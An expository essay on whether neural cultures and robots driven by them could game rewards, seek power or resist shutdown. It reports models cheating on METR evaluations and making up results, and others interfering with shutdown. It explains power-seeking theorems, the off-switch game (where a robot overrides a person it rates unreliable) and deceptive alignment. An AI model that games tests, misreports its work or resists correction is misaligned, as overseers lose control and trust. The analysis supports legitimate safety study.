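A dark room makes the first quantity low, but the theory is about the second. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.99 to being somewhere light and 0.01 to being somewhere dark. Each observation of darkness has a surprise of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and each observation of light has a surprise of about 0.01, so the animal reduces its surprise by leaving the dark room. Some animals live in caves, and Friston and colleagues say that evolution has given them models in which darkness is likely. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the same answer and treats the problem as a misunderstanding of the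 word "surprise".

Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), accept that this reply explains why the animal leaves the room, but they object that it means no behaviour could count against the theory. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave, then people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. Appealing to hunger doesn't settle the matter either. Someone lying in the dark can predict that they will get hungrier, so on this theory it isn't clear why the hunger should make them get up.

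Two groups of defenders responded. *Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark) argues that organisms have built-in predictions that are too hopeful. An animal's body predicts adequate glucose even during a famine. Hunger contradicts that prediction, and the animal removes the contradiction by finding food. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues) argues that an agent minimising surprise over a long period does better if it explores now, because what it learns makes later events easier to predict. This curiosity comes from a mathematical term that rewards expected gains in information. The term follows from applying the theory to sequences of future actions, so it wasn't added just to escape the objection.

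In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone object that a prediction counts as optimistic only if it matches what somebody wants, whereas the theory was supposed to explain behaviour without separate desires. They also object that Seth and colleagues never say how long the long term is. Finally, they imagine a "Homeostatic Room", where an intravenous drip and a thermostat make every bodily prediction come true, but people would presumably still leave.

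The theory's defenders have shown that it needn't predict that animals stay in the dark, but its critics are right that it predicts very little until someone specifies what the organism expects. Even a sympathetic discussion, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, says that what the organism minimises differs between species and individuals.

This gap matters much more for a neural culture than for an animal, because nobody has measured what a culture "expects". A culture in a CL1 already lives in something close to the Homeostatic Room, since its life support runs regardless of what the neurons do. Moving the robot wouldn't bring it food, so the argument from glucose doesn't apply. The argument from curiosity applies only if the tissue takes account of long sequences of future input, and the Pong results don't show that it does.

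The Pong cultures that got a silent pause after a miss didn't learn to miss, which counts against the idea that cultures seek silence. But each pause was brief, and the cultures had no way to keep the input off. A more direct test would be to let a culture switch off its input permanently, perhaps by holding the paddle in one corner, and see whether it learned to do so.

According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), artificial learners have their own version of the dark room, a state in which the agent collects a high reward by exploiting a weakness in the design. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes could do very well by dirtying clean clothes and washing them again.

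### Software that games its score

In the best-known early case, OpenAI trained a program in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to hit them. Its boat caught fire, ran into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. The program had tried many actions and kept those that scored well, with no concept of cheating.

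The boat and bicycle examples are old, and their programs were much simpler than today's. Current evidence comes mainly from language-model agents, which use software tools to take actions over many steps. In June 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had gamed the score in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks. On a broader set of software tasks, the figure was under 1%. One likely reason is that the model could see the scoring program in the first set.

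A year later the problem was bad enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026) tried to find the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model that it had tested with the same basic set-up, and Sol's score depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts:

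| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates are based on the same model and the same answers, but the highest is at least 23 times the lowest. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

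This is good evidence that a capable system can get a high score in ways its testers didn't want, but weaker evidence about what causes the behaviour. METR observed the finished model and not its training, and it says that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. The test wasn't fully independent, because OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety document for GPT-5.6, as quoted by the trade publication R&D World, that the model cheated on tasks and made up research results.

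METR is somewhat reassured by how visible the cheating was, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would be more worried by a future model that seemed to misbehave much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, an engineer who penalises every fault that shows up in testing can't be sure whether the penalties remove all the faults or only those the tests can find.

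Sol's methods required reading and writing code, so they are not evidence of what a layer of neurons could do. The boat is a closer comparison, because its program needed only a score, a few possible actions and many attempts. A culture in a closed loop has all of these, though it gets far fewer attempts than a simulated boat.

### Whether a neural culture has done any of this

No published experiment appears to document specification gaming by a neural culture. The cultures' trial and error has been harmless, as when the Doom cultures walked into walls and shot at them. Side effects could hardly arise, because almost everything the cultures controlled was simulated.

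This is little reassurance, because there have been few experiments and most gave the tissue only two or three possible actions, which leaves little room for an unexpected strategy. Researchers also tend to report the score and not how the culture achieved it, so a culture that raised its score without learning the task could be mistaken for one that had learned it.

Kagan and colleagues checked whether the culture was getting long rallies by leaving the paddle in a corner. A parked paddle would miss most opening balls, but it could sustain a long rally if the ball settled into a path that kept meeting it. Sessions with more long rallies would then also tend to have more missed opening balls, but the researchers found that they had fewer. This makes a parked paddle an unlikely explanation for the overall result, though a correlation across many sessions can't rule it out in any single one.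 The researchers also compared different layouts of the motor regions beforehand, to make sure that the incoming pulses alone didn't push the paddle towards the ball.

The closest thing to a documented case comes from neurons trained to play the video game Doom, and the fault was in the software. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) reports on the notes that the independent researcher Sean Cole published with his code. Cole used a decoder, the program that turns spikes into moves, that also learned during training. He warned that it "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it tended to start choosing the moves itself instead of translating the neurons' choices. Cole wanted the neurons to play, but the training rewarded good play from any part of the system, and a conventional program can learn to play well more easily than living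 tissue can.

Cole included settings that replace the neurons' spikes with random noise or with nothing, so that others can test whether the cells matter. The project's documentation, *doom neuron*, says learning stopped completely in both cases. It adds that the published footage came from a simpler decoder that only computed a weighted sum of the spikes. Without spikes, such a decoder has nothing to add up, so it can't play by itself.

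These are the developer's own results, and they are weaker evidence of learning in the neurons than they seem. Replacing the spikes with noise would ruin the play even if the neurons were only relaying signals from encoding software that had learned to trigger the right spikes. According to the documentation, the reward also kept improving in tests where the encoding software was frozen. This is stronger evidence, and it would suggest that the tissue itself was changing, provided that the decoder was frozen too.

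In the wheeled robot, the culture may not be the only part that can learn to satisfy the teaching signal without serving its purpose. If the interface software also learns, it could come to drive the robot in circles while the neurons contribute nothing, and replacing the culture wouldn't stop the circling.

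## Whether a learner would seek power or resist being switched off

An engineer who finds the wheeled robot driving in circles can switch it off. Some researchers argue that a capable enough system might resist this, because almost any goal is easier to reach while the system is running. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gave an early version of the argument.

Omohundro's example was a robot that plays chess. A robot that always chose the actions leading to the most chess would choose ones that kept it on, because it can't play when it is off. It would not need a fear of death or a survival instinct to do this. Staying on would be an instrumental goal, which matters only because it helps achieve another goal. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his talk, adds that the robot would try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire more space, time, energy and matter, because these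 would also help it play chess.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system has a goal, so it ranks outcomes and picks actions that lead to better ones.
2. It can predict what its actions will lead to.
3. Most goals are easier to reach with more options, and a system that is off has none.
4. The system therefore tends to keep its options open and avoid shutdown.

Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless a designer explicitly counteracts them. The argument relies on more assumptions than its simplicity suggests, although Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble understanding the logic.

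Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a reply published on a Utrecht University site, objects that a chess program only chooses between chess moves. More computing power would let it search further into the game, but it would never find the power plug, because the plug isn't part of the game. This is right about chess programs but less reassuring about a robot that plans its movements around a room, since its model of the room could include the plug. So the second premise has to cover the switch itself, because being good at the task isn't enough.

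Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether a system would seek power just because power would help it achieve its goals. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, a system whose goals included obeying its operator could leave its off switch alone even if disabling it would help with its task. The fear that AI systems will take over from humanity depends on a much stronger premise, that they would pursue power far enough to disempower everyone permanently.

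### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) turns the premise about options into a theorem. The researchers use a standard model called a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite list of states, a list of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward. The researchers keep the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and ask how often avoiding shutdown is optimal.

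Suppose a robot can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose between three others: parked by the bench, by the charger or by the door. It remains in whichever state it reaches. If the rewards for the four states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The robot therefore has to stay on to reach the best state in three cases out of four. If staying on led to *n* final states, the probability would be *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99% for 99 states.

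The example also works with fixed rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, which can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and staying on is better in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use this kind of rearrangement to define "most" reward functions. Their general result is weaker than the example, because it guarantees only that the arrangements favouring shutdown never outnumber those favouring the alternatives.

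They also define power as a quantity:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the most reward an agent could collect starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in that state, which the agent can't influence. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The average is over possible reward functions. If rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. The state where the robot can still choose has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

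"Power" here means the ability to achieve a range of goals, which need not involve control over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

The theorem about shutdown depends on several assumptions:

- The number of states is finite, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
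- It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. A robot that looked only one move ahead would compare "off" with "still choosing", and with random rewards either would be equally likely to win.
- Shutdown is a single state with no way out.
- Every arrangement of the rewards counts equally, although designers don't hand out rewards at random.

Thorstad objects to how the theorem counts states. Suppose the off switch sends the robot into Dreamland, his name for a set of harmless routines, such as counting sheep, that it can never leave. If Dreamland has nine final states and staying on still has three, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve, so most reward functions now favour pressing the switch. If real agents would behave this way, engineers could remove the danger by adding pointless routines. If a sensible agent would instead treat all nine routines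 as much the same as being off, counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

He also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them, so an agent that gives "off" the highest value will switch itself off no matter how many other arrangements would favour staying on. Both objections are good. The theorem still counters the common claim that a machine would avoid shutdown only if somebody gave it a survival instinct, but it can't be used to estimate how likely any particular machine is to avoid shutdown.

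### Why training is different from planning

An optimal policy gives the best action even in situations that have never come up, whereas training strengthens whatever behavior scored well during training. If a learner never meets an off switch in that time, its training gives it no particular reason to press the switch or avoid it.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) point out in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. They extend the earlier result to systems that aren't optimal but are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a system's settings can redirect it from one outcome to others.

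Their example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three outcomes: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. If we give these outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order, being killed has the highest value in two of the six orders, so a player that maximises value survives in the other four. A player that picks an outcome at random also survives two times in three and meets their condition, though it has no goal and predicts nothing. A tendency to survive in this statistical sense therefore needn't involve any effort to survive.

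Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, deal with training more directly. They start from the goals that fit everything an agent did in training. For the program that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level, these include reaching the coin and reaching the end. They then consider the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on and can't return to any state it met in training. Training gave it no information about the rewards there, so the counting argument applies again. If the agent can keep returning to any of *n* states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit its training favour avoiding shutdown. For three states, that is again three quarters.

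This result is a proof rather than an experiment, and Krakovna and Kramar list its assumptions. The agent has to learn a goal, and that goal has to be a random pick from all those that fit its training, which is doubtful because a training method may favour some goals over others. Later rewards must count nearly as much as immediate ones, and rewards must never be negative. The last condition matters for neural cultures because a burst of disruptive pulses is more like a penalty than a reward, and an agent that mostly receives penalties could do better by shutting down.

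### Uncertainty as a reason to leave the switch alone

Even an optimal planner may do better by accepting an off switch if it doesn't know exactly what it should be trying to achieve. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but can only assign probabilities to what that might be. The robot has an action in mind and three choices: it can act without permission, which in practice means disabling the switch; it can switch itself off; or it can announce its plan and wait for the person to let it continue or press the switch.

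Suppose the sample-carrying robot is considering a shortcut. It calculates an 80% chance that the shortcut would be worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance that it would ruin an experiment, which would be worth −20.

| Robot's choice | Good shortcut (80%) | Bad shortcut (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a person who is never wrong | 10 | 0 | 8 |
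| Ask a person who is wrong 40% of the time | 6 | −8 | 3.2 |

Asking a reliable person for permission is worth twice as much as acting without it, because the person stops only the bad shortcut. The robot gains information when the person presses the switch. If the switch went off at random, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it connected. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, asking is never worse than the other choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks both a good and a bad result are possible.

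The main objection is that people make mistakes. If the person is wrong with probability *e*, asking is worth 8 − 12*e* on average. When *e* is more than a third, the robot does better by ignoring the person. Sometimes it should ignore them. In the researchers' example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the same calculation would lead a robot to override a competent adult whom it wrongly rated as unreliable.

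Overconfidence makes this worse. If the robot is certain that the shortcut is worth 10, asking is worth only 10(1 − *e*), so even a tiny chance of human error favours disabling the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person who communicates preferences to the robot, and similarly finds that if the person isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

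Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then have trouble proposing anything useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the person's response is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about the shortcut some other way might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

The game also assumes that somebody has built the robot to serve the person's interests. The engineer training a neural culture can't do that directly, because nobody knows a pattern of pulses that means "do what this person would want". Developers who train software have a similar problem, since they choose the training signal but can't directly choose what the trained system will aim for.

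### A goal that nobody specified

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how a trained system might come to have a goal of its own. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything itself; its designer did the searching.

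Training is an optimiser too, because it searches for settings that score well on the training objective. It usually produces something more like the bottle cap, a set of responses that happen to work. But it could also produce a system that does its own searching, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. Such a system chooses its actions using its own objective, called a mesa-objective. The developers never specify this objective, and it only has to lead to good scores during training.

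Their example of a mismatch works like the coin game. Every door in the training maze is red, so a system rewarded for reaching doors might learn to aim for anything red. They also compare training to evolution, though only as an analogy. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who sometimes decide not to have children.

Mesa-optimisation matters for shutdown because it could give a system a goal and the ability to plan without anyone intending it. A mesa-optimiser might also learn to satisfy its training objective only as a means to its own goal, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Good training scores couldn't rule this out, because whether a system is an optimiser depends on how it works internally. Hubinger and colleagues say the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers are very poorly understood.

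Thorstad replies that examples of systems learning the wrong goal mostly involve very simple programs. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise a bad plan when somebody describes one, but it is weak evidence about what a model would do during a task. For example, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, although that model can presumably explain why cheating is wrong.

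Palisade Research reported in 2025 that several language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism even when instructed not to. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls it an open question whether the most advanced models internally represent shutdown as a bad outcome.

### What a neural culture would need

To resist shutdown in the way Omohundro described, a neural culture would need at least four capacities as well as a goal.

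| Capacity | Why the argument needs it | What neural cultures have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | To work out what pressing the switch would do | Better scores with practice, which simpler mechanisms could also explain |
| Memory | To link the switch to its effects and act on the link later | Learning that mostly fades within an hour or between sessions |
| A representation of the off switch | To respond to the switch differently from other things | Nothing so far |
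| A means of affecting the switch | To block it, disable it or move out of reach | Nothing so far |

The evidence on prediction is the hardest to interpret, because the Pong results could come from predicting the ball or from simply avoiding stimulation. *The Physical Basis of Prediction* (Hill, 2025) proposes three tasks to test whether organoids form a "world model", an internal model of how their surroundings work. In the simplest task, an organoid moves left or right along a line of eight positions and receives unpredictable stimulation in the last three. The other two are a predator-prey chase and a version of Pong. Hill would also measure the strength of connections between neurons before and after training.

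This is a proposed design without results. Even if an organoid learned to avoid the last three positions, it might only have linked certain inputs with certain movements. Researchers could better test prediction by separately teaching the organoid that a once-safe position now brings disruptive pulses. They could then see whether it stopped moving there before any such move had led to the pulses.

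If shutting down a biological computer kills its cells, the culture can't learn from the experience, because no neurons are left to change. It could learn only from temporary stops, and these might not teach it to resist. Shahaf and Marom used a stop in stimulation as their teaching signal, so if an engineer paused the robot by cutting off all stimulation, the pause might strengthen whatever the culture had just been doing, including the behavior that led the engineer to pause it. This may not happen in practice, since the Pong cultures that got a silent pause after each miss didn't learn to miss. Neither experiment gives reason to expect a culture to avoid being switched off.

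The culture has no representation of the switch because the interface software has never given it one. In the grid task, the culture received only the odour reading and could affect only the simulation. An engineer could change this by connecting the culture to a camera that detects a person approaching the switch and to motors that can drive the robot away. The culture would then have the inputs and outputs it needed to avoid the switch, but it would still have to learn what the person's approach meant.

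A learner can also come to avoid a switch by habit, without planning. Suppose a learning program controls the wheeled robot, and a technician at the bench stops it for five minutes whenever it passes. Careful driving earned 12 points a minute in the earlier example, so the program loses 60 points with each stop. If it adds up its points over the whole session, it will come to favour routes that avoid the technician. This can happen even if the program has no concept of a switch, as long as there are enough interruptions and its learning method connects the lost points with the route. Some learning algorithms are designed so that interruptions don't have this effect.

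No published experiment appears to show a neural culture learning from a loss spread over several minutes. In the Pong experiment, feedback came immediately after each hit or miss, and in the cart-pole experiment, an ordinary program tracked performance. In a device that combines a culture with learning software, as Cole's Doom project did, the software is therefore much more likely than the neurons to learn to seek power or resist being switched off.

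## What changes when a learner controls a physical device

A robot can hurt somebody by turning the wrong way at the wrong moment, even if it never seeks power or resists shutdown. Researchers have been connecting living neurons to robots for more than 25 years. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the work to a 2000 project that linked neurons from a lamprey, an eel-like fish, to a mobile robot.

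The practical case for such robots is still mostly speculative. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* suggests that organoids could help machines learn and make decisions more flexibly in the real world. But in one of the most thorough experiments so far, the researchers said an ordinary program would have steered better than the neurons did.

### Who was driving

Steve Potter's group called its machines "hybrots", from "hybrid" and "robot". *Dynamics of Embodied Dissociated Cortical Cultures* (Bakkum, 2007) describes three bodies controlled by living neurons: a simulated animal, a mobile robot and a drawing arm. The first such systems mainly showed that the connection between neurons and body worked. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* notes that cultures had controlled a simulated animal and a mobile robot without a defined goal, so the movements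 couldn't show whether the neurons had improved at anything.

Other groups built similar machines. *Connecting Neurons to a Mobile Robot* (Novellino, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2007) describes a two-way link between rat neurons and a robot. In *Robot-Embodied Neuronal Networks as an Interactive Model of Learning* (Shultz, Lee and colleagues, 2017), mouse neurons received video signals and sent output to a robot arm. *Application of Hierarchical Dissociated Neural Network in Closed-Loop Hybrid System* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2015) reports that a real robot searched better when its neuron culture had four connected parts than when it was one undivided network.

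In all of these machines, conventional software sits between the neurons and the motors, and it often does the harder part. The review *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* describes a wheeled robot that Kevin Warwick and colleagues steered around obstacles using a culture of neurons. *A Novel Robot System Integrating Biological and Mechanical Intelligence* presents another that searched for objects in an arena, and *Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators* reports connecting brain organoids to a four-legged robot over Wi-Fi. Two other experiments, which are more informative about learning, used simulated bodies. Bakkum, Chao and Potter reported one in *Spatio-temporal electrical stimuli shape behavior of an embodied cortical network* (2008), and Tessadori, Bisio and colleagues reported the other in *Modular Neuronal Assemblies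 Embodied in a Closed-Loop Environment* (2012).

| System | Body | What the neurons' activity set | What conventional software did | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warwick's robot | Real, wheeled | When to turn | Sent a pulse when an obstacle appeared and carried out the turn | None needed |
| Bakkum and colleagues | Simulated animal | Movement | Searched for training pulses that helped | Yes, within tens of minutes |
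| Tessadori and colleagues | Simulated, wheeled | Speed of each wheel, within limits | Read the sensors and sent training pulses after collisions | Some improvement |
| *A Novel Robot System* | Real, wheeled | Direction of travel | Turned the positions of the robot and the objects into pulses | Preliminary signs |
| Organoid robot | Real, four-legged | Response to a flash of light | Detected the obstacle and triggered a preset light signal | None needed |

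Two of the three real robots needed only a dependable reflex. When the organoid robot's laser sensor detected an obstacle at about 25 centimetres, the same light signal followed each time. Avoiding the obstacle wouldn't by itself show that the organoid had learned anything.

Published accounts don't always make clear how much the tissue contributed to controlling a device. In one early project, a culture controlled the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* says the cultures learned to keep the aircraft stable. *An Overview* describes a loop that compared the neurons' responses with an original reference and used the difference to correct the flight, so the loop could have provided much of the control.

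Cortical Labs' robot dog raises the same question, since it too depends on a program to translate neural activity into movements.

### Training a culture to steer

Bakkum and colleagues trained a living network to produce patterns of activity they had chosen in advance. They didn't need to know how its neurons were connected, because a program kept trying training pulses and favoured those that worked. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks*, by the same three researchers, describes such a search in a simulation. The program began with 660 pulse patterns for each quarter of a circular field. If a pattern improved the simulated animal's movement, the program added a copy to the pool, which raised the chance of choosing it from 1 in 660 to 2 in 661. If a pattern made the movement worse, the program removed a copy but always kept at least one.

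In the living network, two hours of training produced changes that stayed above the baseline for 80 minutes. Bakkum's thesis also reports a test much like the stricter control that the Pong experiment lacked. He replayed a sequence of training pulses without linking it to the network's behaviour, and it produced no lasting change. This is good evidence that the pulses alone weren't enough, but it doesn't establish why. Bakkum also found that training required different pulses at different times, so the replayed sequence may have failed because it arrived when the network was in the wrong state.

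Tessadori and colleagues used 17 cultures of neurons from rat embryos. Each steered a simulated robot for 20 minutes around a circular arena with fixed obstacles, then for another 20 minutes with training switched on. The closer an obstacle was on one side, the faster the pulses to that side's input electrode. Every tenth of a second, the software counted spikes in two output regions and set the speed of each wheel:

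speed = *v*min + (*v*max − *v*min) × (*f*now + *f*before) / (2 × *f*max)

Here *f*now and *f*before are the firing rates in the current and previous tenths of a second. The experimenters set the wheel's lowest and highest speeds and the firing rate at which it reaches its top speed. When an obstacle is near on the left, the left wheel should speed up and turn the robot to the right. After a collision in the training run, the software sent 20 pulses a second for two seconds to the input on the side of the impact. The researchers hoped this would strengthen a response that had been too weak to turn the robot.

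The robot drove farther between collisions with the loop closed than when the team withheld the sensory pulses or used an array without cells. Training increased the distance even more. The six cultures that grew in two linked chambers did better than the 11 undivided ones.

The number of collisions per second is weaker evidence of improvement, because it fell significantly only when the divided cultures received training. One possible reason is that stronger neural responses turn the wheels faster, so a robot can travel further between collisions without colliding less often. For example, a robot that moves at 10 centimetres a second and hits something every 50 centimetres has 12 collisions a minute. If training raises its speed to 15 centimetres a second and the distance between collisions to 75 centimetres, it still has 12 collisions a minute, but each involves 2.25 times as much kinetic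 energy. The training run also always came second, so extra time in the loop could account for part of the gain.

### Reading silence and noise as commands

The wheel-speed formula sets both wheels to their lowest speed when the culture fires no spikes. Unless the experimenters set that speed to zero, a robot whose neurons have died keeps driving. This happened with the arrays that had no cells, where the robot moved in an almost straight line until it hit something.

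The opposite happens in a burst, when neurons all over the culture fire together. Both firing rates then reach the maximum, and the robot drives straight ahead at top speed. Tessadori and colleagues found that their undivided cultures tended to fire in sync like this, which is one reason they grew others in separate chambers.

The software can also detect spikes where there are none. With an empty array, the simulated robot still changed direction slightly, and the researchers think the program had counted background noise or leftover signals from the stimulation as neural activity. The effect was tiny in their set-up, but some decoders would magnify it. In Hill's proposed design for organoids, the software compares two groups of electrodes and moves the agent left or right depending on which group recorded more spikes. A count of 51 against 50 moves it as far as 100 against none, so if this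 decoder controlled a wheeled robot, a single false spike could determine which way it turned.

### A quarter of a second is 25 centimetres

A robot moving at 1 metre a second, whose control loop takes 250 milliseconds, travels 25 centimetres before it starts to respond. The delay might consist of 20 milliseconds for the sensor, 50 for the neurons, 100 to count their spikes, and 80 for the network connection and the motors. The organoid robot's sensor signalled an obstacle at about 25 centimetres, so a robot with this speed and delay would reach the obstacle just as it began to react.

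It then has to stop. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the rate of braking, the total stopping distance is:

distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

If a robot takes a quarter of a second to respond and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, then at 1 metre per second it travels 25 centimetres before it starts braking and another 25 before it stops. At 2 metres per second, it travels 50 centimetres before braking and another metre before stopping, so doubling the speed triples the total stopping distance.

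Some of the delay comes from recording long enough to get a reliable reading. Tessadori's team counted spikes for a tenth of a second and averaged each result with the previous one, which made movement smoother but meant that part of each command was up to 200 milliseconds old. The cart-pole experiment read its organoids for 200 or 300 milliseconds before each push, during which a robot moving at 1 metre a second would travel 20 to 30 centimetres. The culture that searched for simulated food took two to four seconds per move, during which the same robot would travel 2 to 4 metres.

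Splitting the system between computers can add more delay. *Neural interface and system overview*, a page from a Norwegian university project, describes separate servers for the electrode array, the robot and the interpretation of neural activity. Sending data between them takes time, and a connection that usually takes 20 milliseconds may occasionally take 500. The designer has to plan for the slow case, because one late message can endanger someone in the robot's way even if the average delay is short.

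Training can cause a longer gap in sensing. In Tessadori's experiment, the training pulses lasted two seconds and went to the same input that carried obstacle signals to the culture. A real robot that kept moving at 1 metre a second would travel 2 metres without those signals, so it would need to stand still while it learned.

### A culture that changes on the job

Neurons can change their responses without any teaching signal. In one of Bakkum's experiments, a culture received a pulse every two seconds, alternating between two electrodes. He kept one electrode fixed and moved the other every 40 minutes. Within five minutes of a move, the timing of signals triggered by the fixed electrode had changed by up to 4 milliseconds, or 40%. After more than five hours, the delay of one signal had fallen by 13 milliseconds, or 74%. The changes were minimal when drugs blocked communication between the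 neurons, which rules out the electrodes as the main cause.

A robot that drove from an empty corridor into a cluttered room would change its culture's input in much the same way. A timing difference of a few milliseconds hardly matters to a program that counts spikes over a tenth of a second, but it could matter a great deal to one that reads the exact timing of each spike. Either way, testing the robot in the corridor only tests the culture as it was before the change.

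Cultures also age and die. The CL1's neurons last six months at most, so a robot that used them for five years would need at least ten cultures in succession. Schottlender and colleagues say the organoids in FinalSpark's Neuroplatform last two to twelve weeks, so a robot that used those would need even more.

Each culture wires itself differently, so one cannot simply be swapped for another. Before each experiment, Tessadori's team had to stimulate eight to ten sites 40 times each to find usefully connected inputs and outputs. A good safety record with one culture is therefore weak evidence that the next will be safe, even if the robot and all its software stay the same.

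### Faulty sensors

Tessadori and colleagues had two real robots that worked with their system, but they reported only the simulated experiments. The camera that tracked the real robots sometimes lost them, and the lighting in the room affected the infrared distance sensors. The researchers thought it unwise to add that much unpredictability at such an early stage. This was sensible for an experiment on neurons, but their results leave out unreliable sensing, one of the main causes of failure in physical robots.

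Their software averaged the readings from three sensors on each side, where 1 meant contact and 0 meant the far side of the arena. Suppose all three should read 0.9, but one is broken and reads 0. The average falls to 0.6, and the culture receives slower pulses, as if the obstacle were farther away. The neurons cannot detect the fault because the software combines the readings before any pulse reaches them.

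A learner may adapt to a faulty sensor, which is useful but also dangerous. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks* describes how researchers in the lamprey experiment changed the sensitivity of the sensors on one side of the robot. The tissue tended to compensate for the imbalance, but the long-term changes in behaviour were unpredictable. If a technician later repaired such a sensor, the compensation would push the robot off course until the tissue adapted again.

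### People are not part of the arena

The obstacles in Tessadori's arena never moved. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.4 metres a second while the robot approaches at 1 metre a second, the gap closes at 2.4 metres a second. During a 250-millisecond delay, the gap then shrinks by 60 centimetres, compared with 25 centimetres for a stationary obstacle.

The sensors could also miss people, because legs are narrow. Each simulated sensor detected objects along a single line, and the lines nearest the front pointed 30 degrees to either side. At 25 centimetres ahead of the robot, these two lines are 2 × 25 × tan 30° apart, or about 29 centimetres, so a leg 12 centimetres wide could stand between them undetected. As with the glass door, more training in the same place wouldn't help.

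An engineer can add a forward-facing sensor, and real sensors usually cover a cone instead of a line. But someone first has to think of the case the sensors miss, and testing a layout that works well among fixed obstacles does little to reveal it.

### Accidents that a simulation can undo

When Tessadori's robot hit something, the program immediately moved it back to the last place where it had been at least 20 pixels from any object. The simulated animal in *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks* reappeared near the centre if it left its field. In Hill's proposed avoidance task, the program stops the organoid from moving past either end of its line. But nothing would stop a wheeled robot from driving off the edge of a workbench.

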